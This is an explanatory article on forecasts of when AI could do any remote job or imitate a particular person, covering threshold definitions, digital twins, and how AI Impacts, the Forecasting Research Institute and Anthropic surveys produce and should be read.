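# Forecasts of when AI could do any remote job and imitate particular people

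## What counts as human-level remote work and as imitating a particular person

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will match people at some range of activities. Two abilities bear directly on whether an AI could take a person's place: doing any job that people can do through a computer, at the level of a competent worker, and imitating a particular person closely enough to stand in for them. Many people have published dates for remote work, but few have for imitation. Either kind of date is hard to interpret without knowing what the forecaster was counting.

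Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. This is an AI agent that joins a company and goes through the same onboarding as a new hire. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits code changes. When it gets a big project, it works independently for the equivalent of several weeks and completes it.

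Imitating a particular person is different from doing a job well. Suppose a structural engineer retires after thirty years, and her firm builds a model from her emails, drawings and review comments. A junior colleague asks it whether a certain joint is adequate. Any good engineer could give a competent answer, but the firm wants the answer she would give, reflecting her caution about corrosion and her long-standing dislike of one supplier's bolts. A model that answers, writes, speaks or acts as one named individual is usually called a digital twin.

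### Thresholds for remote work

Most debate about dates uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, but definitions vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight, ranging from AI that does most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several forecasters use a firmer target, defined by how many jobs AI could do.

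In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A fully remote job is one in which a person can do every task through a computer and a network connection. The word "current" matters because people move to other tasks as AI takes over some of them, so a threshold that changed with the job market might never be reached.

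Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" describes a product more than a share of jobs, though he expected it to automate every job that people could do remotely. In his view, the chatbots of 2024 lacked three things it would need: a way to absorb a company's context as an employee does in the first month, the ability to keep working on one problem for weeks, and free use of a computer. Companies get value from weaker models only after they rebuild their workflows around them, which a drop-in worker would not require. He thought this rebuilding might take so long that the drop-in worker would arrive before companies had finished it, in which case much of the economic effect would come suddenly.

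A question on the prediction market Manifold uses the drop-in remote worker as its test of AGI, but excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person. An AI that is slower but much cheaper, or more expensive but much faster, might count if it commonly makes sense to use it instead of hiring a person. The question's author did not specify what share of the remote workforce this must hold for.

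The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. According to a footnote to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after being dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, since there may be too few chips to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

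Surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts set two broader thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both include physical work, such as surgery and truck driving, but leave out roles that inherently call for a human, such as sitting on a jury.

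| Threshold | Work it covers | Standard | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Nine in ten knowledge-work jobs | Intelligent enough to do the job | No |
| Drop-in remote worker | Jobs people can do remotely, with no agreed share | A new hire, at a price and speed that make sense | No |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | The fully remote jobs of 2023 | Able to replace the worker | No |
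| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks; 95% of US remote jobs in the working definition | Top human experts | No |
| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Yes |

HLMI implies the 99% and 90% thresholds, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do the remote ones. Meeting those thresholds does not imply HLMI, since remote work excludes physical tasks such as wiring a house. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, although the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but survey respondents were told to think about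 feasibility and ignore adoption. Their list of definitions also includes a much weaker meaning of HLMI from an older survey, the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, so readers have to check which meaning a forecast uses.

The remote-work thresholds are less neatly ordered. For instance, TED-AI and the 99% threshold do not imply each other. An AI could fill 99% of remote jobs at the level of an ordinary employee and fall well short of the top expert in each field. An AI that automated exactly 95% of US remote jobs would satisfy the AI Futures Project's working definition but miss the 99% threshold, and the last few jobs are presumably the hardest to automate. Three months of preparation with a technology giant's resources also allows a lot of custom engineering, which a drop-in worker is meant to make unnecessary.

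Whether automating 99% of remote jobs would also automate 90% of knowledge work depends on how much knowledge work is remote. Suppose 80 of every 100 knowledge-work jobs are fully remote, and the other 20 involve some time in a courtroom, laboratory or hospital ward. Automating 99% of the 80 remote jobs would automate about 79 of the 100 knowledge-work jobs, which is less than 90%.

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of US wages. They used surveys of what each occupation involves and ruled out those whose workers, for example, spend their days outdoors or operate vehicles. The share was lower in poorer countries. On this estimate, an AI that met the 99% threshold would still be unable to do more than 60% of US jobs, which account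 for a little over half of wages. Fewer people actually work from home than could, so a forecaster who takes "current fully remote jobs" to mean the ones that employers now run remotely is considering a smaller set of jobs.

### Four grades of imitation

Imitating a particular person can mean anything from sounding like them on the telephone to doing their job. The most basic form is copying their voice or appearance. A model learns to do this from recordings, and it succeeds if people who know the person do not notice the imitation. The words can come from any source, including a fraudster's script.

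Writing style is a little harder to imitate, because the model has to choose the words. An email passes if the supposed sender's colleagues cannot tell it from real ones. But a model can match a person's style and still get the content wrong, for example by declining an invitation that the person would have accepted.

Predicting a person's answers and choices is a deeper form of imitation, and easier to score. A researcher puts the same questions to the person and the model and counts the matches. The count is hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is how often the person gives the same answers when asked again later. If a woman repeats 75% of her answers after two weeks, and the model matches 60% of them, the model has reached 80% of the ceiling. The floor is the score possible without any information about her. It can be high, because on a question where nine in ten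 people agree, a model can score well by giving the majority answer.

The most demanding grade is doing a person's work as they would do it, as in the case of the retired engineer. The model must have her skill and her judgement, including in situations nobody asked her about while she worked there. It does not need her voice, so a model could meet this grade without meeting all the less demanding ones. For example, a twin that works by email could do her job well but immediately fail to pass for her on the telephone.

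General competence is not enough to imitate a particular person, because a task can have several good answers. Two excellent engineers can review the same drawing and object to different things. To predict what one of them will object to, a model needs information about her. If no record shows her stating a preference or acting on it, even a more intelligent model could recover it only by luck. A faithful imitation also includes her mistakes, so a model that corrects them to give the best answer imitates her less accurately.

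Imitating a person also doesn't give an AI that person's competence. Cloning the engineer's voice doesn't reproduce their knowledge, and a model that predicts how the engineer votes may be useless for a beam calculation. The Manifold question's rules include a similar point about likeness to people in general. They refer to a long, hostile Turing test in which AI experts interview hidden people and machines for at least two hours each and try to tell them apart. The question's author treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because an AI might pass and then lose coherence after a few hours. The author would also reject a result in which the judges spotted the machine because it was too clever or too fast. One commenter objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI. So an AI can fail to resemble a person for reasons other than a lack of ability. Even a pass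 would show only that an AI resembles people in general, not that it resembles the engineer.

The most demanding grade of imitation is doing a person's work as that person would do it. An AI that could do this for anyone in a fully remote job could also replace those workers, so it would already meet the 99% threshold. A forecaster is therefore inconsistent if they expect this kind of imitation, for remote workers in general, before the automation of remote jobs. Either could come first when the imitation covers only voice, style or the prediction of answers, or only one person who has a simple job and is well documented. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of one person's brain detailed enough to reproduce their behaviour, is a special case because it would carry over both skill and manner.

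### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over a range of years, and a single date summarizes it. Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 (his median year) and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

The spacing of those years is typical, with a longer stretch on the late side than on the early side. In one extreme case, in December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. His 50% date was five years after his 10% date, but more than fifty years before his 90% date. He has since revised these figures. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that growth in computing power and research staff slows further into the future, which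 spreads the uncertainty over more years.

When a forecast has a long tail of later years, the most likely single year (the mode) comes earlier than the median. For example, an invented forecast might give an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the remaining 48% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. The same forecast can fairly be described as "most likely in 2027" or "probably not before 2031".

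Newspapers have confused different kinds of forecast dates. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and several outlets later reported that its forecasters had pushed their dates back a long way. The group corrected these reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Four newspapers had compared the old mode, or most likely date, with the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of many simulated runs. One of the four, the Washington Post, had also compared the old mode with one forecaster's new median. His median had moved later, but by less than that comparison suggested, because his old median was already later than the old mode.

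Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a kind of work also differ from forecasts of when it will do much of that work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than having AI take over a job.

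Alexander estimates the length of this delay, which he calls the diffusion gap. He measures it from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and notes that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. A capable AI could also do much of the integration work that slows companies down. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap.

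Adding Alexander's median gap to his median arrival year gives roughly the mid-2040s for AI doing half of knowledge work, though the medians of lopsided distributions do not add exactly. He also expects a median of four years between AGI and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human experts in most fields. If so, there may never be a settled period in which AI workers of ordinary human ability are widespread and nothing better exists.

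Many forecasts are also conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters state that their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They admit that they had been unclear about this before, and that some had been assuming it while their published notes implied the opposite. This condition can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by 2032 if nobody slows development, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to push the event past that year. The overall chance by 2032 is then 70% of 50%, or 35%, so the forecaster's unconditional median is later than 2032.

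## Surveys of AI researchers and AI company staff

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, is the longest-running survey that asks AI researchers for dates. In the latest round, researchers collectively estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was much later, 2098.

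Neither question is specifically about remote work, but HLMI includes it, so a researcher who expects HLMI by 2042 should, to be consistent, expect AI to be able to do remote jobs by then. The same reasoning applied to full automation of labour gives a latest date of 2098, which is too late to be very useful. How much we can learn about remote work from the survey depends on how AI Impacts derives these dates and why they are so far apart.

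### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on where they have published, not their reputation or views. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). By 2023 it was contacting about 20,000 people from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

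Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labour. Respondents also gave dates for four occupations and 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website and writing a song that could pass for a new one by a popular musician.

AI Impacts asks for every date in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half get fixed years and estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions should give the same forecast, since someone who thinks the chance reaches 50% after 20 years should answer "20 years" to one and "50%" to the other.

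Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the survey question fixes the probability or the number of years. AI Impacts found this framing effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and lists the raw answers. Among people given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years. Among people given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was only 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. Grace and colleagues put the processed results at 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 years for fixed years. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2023 survey's published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

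To combine the answers, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve shows that person's probability that the event has happened by any given year. It is a cumulative gamma distribution, whose probability density t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). Here k sets the shape, and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. Because only k and θ can be adjusted, the curve often misses at least one of the three points. In a bad case that Adamczewski found, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

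AI Impacts then averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI exists within t years, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the group's probability is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which the researchers' average probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), F(t), reaches 50%. For example, if three researchers give HLMI a 95%, a 50% and a 5% chance of arriving by 2047, their average for that year is 50%, even though one is nearly certain HLMI will arrive by then and another is nearly certain it won't.

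Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the mean. When Adamczewski averaged the years respondents gave for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, he got about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### The dates so far

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier and much smaller survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked 170 people by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the median answer for 50% was 2040. They used the weaker meaning of HLMI, which requires only typical human ability in most professions, so the date is not comparable with those from AI Impacts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Others worked specifically on building general intelligence, so they might be expected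 to favour early dates.

Definitions continued to vary in later surveys by other groups. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), which surveyed researchers in 2019, counted machines as human-level once they could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has changed.

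| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported its dates and response figures. The 2022 survey's date for HLMI sometimes appears as 2060 because AI Impacts recalculated it after cleaning the data. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain this in a footnote to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

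Researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved much earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. AI Impacts' decision to start inviting people from four more venues doesn't explain the shift, because people from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else.

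Researchers' views on specific tasks changed much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, even though HLMI had an earlier one. If researchers based their HLMI dates on a list of what AI still had to learn, the task and HLMI dates would presumably move together. It seems more likely that many of them changed their general sense of how fast the field was progressing.

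### Every task by 2042, but every occupation by 2098

In each of the first three rounds, the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were more than sixty years apart, although the two should arrive at about the same time. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so both groups should hold similar views.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected humanity to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". For some of that time, AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. He thought respondents had chosen not to think about it too hard.

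The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not cause it. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those asked for the probability within fixed numbers of years, the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%.

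Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. A researcher who fears a war or a collapse in funding might therefore give a later date for full automation. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, though. Adamczewski calculates that respondents gave full automation a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI a chance above 50% by the same year. For disruption alone to explain this difference, researchers would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by mid-century.

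The order of the questions could matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest cases may well give later dates than people who consider "every task" in the abstract. If so, the HLMI date is probably too early, since respondents gave it without those cases in mind.

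Researchers most often named computer and mathematical occupations as the last to be automated, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Much of that computer and mathematical work is remote, so a good many researchers did not see computer-based jobs as easy to automate. Some of them may have been thinking of their own job.

Two other explanations come from AI Impacts' experience of testing the questions. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a person who lifts and carries things, and "task" a problem to solve. If so, many respondents answered the HLMI question as if it were about cognitive work, and 2042 is closer to a direct forecast for remote jobs than to a latest possible date. Respondents may also have taken "full automation of labour" to mean that machines have actually taken over the jobs, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The 2098 date would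 then include the delay between machines being able to do the jobs and actually doing them.

For someone who wants a date for remote work, the HLMI date is more useful than the occupation date if respondents were thinking about robots or adoption when they answered the occupation question, but less reliable if they simply thought harder about occupations. AI Impacts has not established which explanation is right, and more than one could apply.

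Another result from 2023 weakly supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Projecting each researcher's past rate of progress forward gives a median of 19 years until their area reaches human level, close to the group's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for full automation of labour. But this projection assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, and reaching human level in one area of AI research is a much smaller achievement than doing every task.

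### How far the analysis moves the result

Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that both questions concern the same event. He used the median of the individual probabilities, whereas AI Impacts had used the mean, and he replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
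|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only (HLMI), AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only (full automation of labour), AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His pooled median is 26 years later than the HLMI date, which he found commentators report far more often than the date for occupations. Most of the difference came from pooling the questions and taking the median, and very little came from using different curves. His date for occupations, 2110, differs slightly from the 2116 that AI Impacts published.

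Taking the median matters because respondents are so divided on full automation of labour. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, where few respondents' views lie. The median depends on which cluster is larger, so it stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. This is why his pooled forecast covers a much narrower range of years than either forecast from AI Impacts.

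Adamczewski doesn't claim that 2073 is the correct answer. He had moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Pooling is reasonable for someone with no idea which question researchers answered more sensibly. But for remote work there is some reason to prefer the question about tasks, because two of the explanations for the gap suggest that researchers answering the occupation question were also considering robots or adoption. A date halfway between two contradictory answers may also match nobody's considered view.

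He was most confident about changing the presentation to show how much researchers disagree. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He recommends quoting at least two points from the forecast, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median year. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds.

### Who answers, and how much thought they give

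Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically got about 10%. AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders, and in 2023 described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people left after seeing the questions, as 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end.

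For her most direct check, she looked only at people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the risk result, but it doesn't address the forecast dates.

For dates, the known bias is in the opposite direction, towards a slightly later forecast. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Grace accepts that some bias probably remains and suggests measuring it by paying some people much more than the usual $50. Her defence is also based on the 2023 survey. In 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies,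 of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was only 10%, so non-respondents could have affected the result more.

Critics have also asked whether the surveys favour the views of their funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

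The complaint that respondents give the questions little thought is harder to answer. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and in 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. As Grace and colleagues point out, this figure shows that people with an ideological interest in the subject do not dominate the sample. It also means that more than nine in ten of the "expert" dates come from people who have not studied the question closely. Their expertise is in building AI systems, and specialists in other fields have often forecast badly.

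The researchers who ran the survey largely concede this. Answers vary so widely that most must be wrong, and they shift with apparently trivial changes in wording. Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of a few thousand well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. A large group can be fairly accurate on average even when its members are not, but only if their errors are not all in the same direction, and the framing effects suggest that many of them are.

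The surveys probably also under-represent staff at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks so because those companies publish less and less at the venues it uses to find people to invite. Including more of these staff would add knowledge, because they see new models first, but also bias, because their careers and often their shares depend on AI's success.

The latest answers are also nearly two years old. Researchers gave them in December 2024, and over the previous 14 months the forecast date for HLMI had moved five years closer. A new survey with the same questions would probably give a date before 2042, unless the trend has reversed.

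In a more recent online poll, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the Romanian news site Playtech reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought it would exist within five years, yet 52% also thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews' definition is far less demanding than HLMI and its sample is very small, so it's unclear from the poll how much of the difference from AI Impacts' dates comes from two years of progress.

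### What AI company staff expect of their own jobs

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed US adults and its own staff about how much of their own job AI could do by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of it, compared with 5% of US workers. This question is easier to answer well than those in AI Impacts' surveys, because people know their own jobs and do not have to imagine every task in the economy.

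The jobs must explain some of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers, while many Americans drive, build or care for people. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do about 37% of US jobs entirely from home. If the workers in the survey resembled the US workforce and all of the 5% had such jobs, they would still be only about one in seven of the people in those jobs.

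The remaining difference could be due to knowledge or bias. Anthropic's employees use the newest models all day and can see what unreleased ones do, so they may have noticed sooner what is coming. But they also chose to join a company whose stated aim is to build very powerful AI, which people who expect little from AI are less likely to do. Anthropic also sells AI for this kind of work, so it benefits when people believe AI will soon do most of a job. The staff may still be right, but a survey that Anthropic ran on its own employees is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do other people's jobs.

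A drop-in remote worker has to handle the whole job. Even if the staff are right and AI does 80% of it, the company would still need someone to do the rest, which might consist of deciding what to build, checking results or taking responsibility for mistakes.

An earlier Anthropic survey covered Claude users, most of whom don't work for the company. The Decoder reports in *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* that about 33% of roughly 9,700 users thought AI could already do 30% to 60% of their tasks. Another 14% put the share at 60% to 90%, and around 4% thought Claude could do their entire job. In its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, Anthropic linked the answers to records of how people used Claude. Those who delegated to it most fully expected it to take on more of their tasks over the next year. They may have learned from experience what AI can do, or they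 may have delegated so much because they were already optimistic about it.

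## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and markets

AI Impacts' surveys take researchers about 15 minutes and don't reward accuracy. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, started a survey designed to get more careful answers. FRI questions the same people about once a month, asks them to write down their reasons, and awards prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this panel, known as LEAP, works.

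### Who sits on the panel

FRI invited people whom a government would be likely to consult about AI. In the first three surveys, or waves, 339 took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament on forecasting world events run by an American intelligence research agency. Their answers help to show whether people skilled at forecasting answer differently from people who know about AI.

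Each wave has five or six questions. In the early waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on them and the median superforecaster 90. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and scores their forecasts once the outcome is known. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. People get the best score on average by giving the probability they actually believe.

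Asking the same people repeatedly also makes changes of opinion easier to interpret. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so part of any shift between surveys could come from different people replying. Sarma and colleagues add that a fixed panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

LEAP also has a problem with who replies. Only about 7% of the experts on FRI's lists completed a survey. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI weights the answers to correct for both differences, which barely changes the results. But weighting can't correct for differences FRI didn't measure, such as how exciting people find the subject.

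The different kinds of expert largely agree. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. People from the AI industry did not generally expect faster progress than economists did. This is surprising given how much Anthropic's staff expect of AI, but only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of the five leading companies.

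### A forecast close to remote work

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked when AGI would arrive, using a definition close to a test of remote work. The AI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

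This standard is stricter than the 99% threshold for remote jobs in that it covers every such occupation and requires the skill of a professional in the top tenth, but it is looser on reliability and cost. An AI that failed at one task in ten could qualify and still be unable to replace anyone completely. An AI that cost five times as much as a person could also qualify, though it might not be worth hiring.

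The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, under the same assumption, expected AGI in 2047.

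It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The overall chance by any year *t* is

P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date is halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057.

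The straight line between those two points is slightly inaccurate. The conditional chance takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%, so its growth is probably slowing, and it may reach 62.5% a little before 2057.

Combining medians could cause a larger error, because the median probability of 80% and the median date of 2050 may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 99%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100, with conditional dates of 2035, 2070 and 2050 respectively. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in Wave 8. But the first panellist reaches an overall 50% chance in about 2035, the second some time after 2070 and the third only in 2100. The median of these three dates is therefore after 2070, much later than 2057. With other combinations it could be earlier. The conversion should be roughly right if the people who most doubt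 AGI also give the latest dates, which seems likely.

Even so, 2057 is strangely late. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI, even though it includes physical work and they answered more than a year earlier, before a period of fast progress. Part of the difference may be that FRI took medians, whereas AI Impacts averaged people's probability curves. FRI also asked about occupations, and in AI Impacts' surveys, questions about occupations drew much later dates than questions about tasks. The definition covers every office job, so panellists had good reason to think of the hardest one. So 2057 is a poor estimate of when AI could do most remote jobs, which would presumably be earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also checked LEAP's forecasts of near-term progress and found that they had mostly been too slow.

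FRI also asked about AI's time horizon, meaning the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that AI can complete at a stated success rate. Other questions were about AI's effects on the United States over the next 20 years.

| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
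| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

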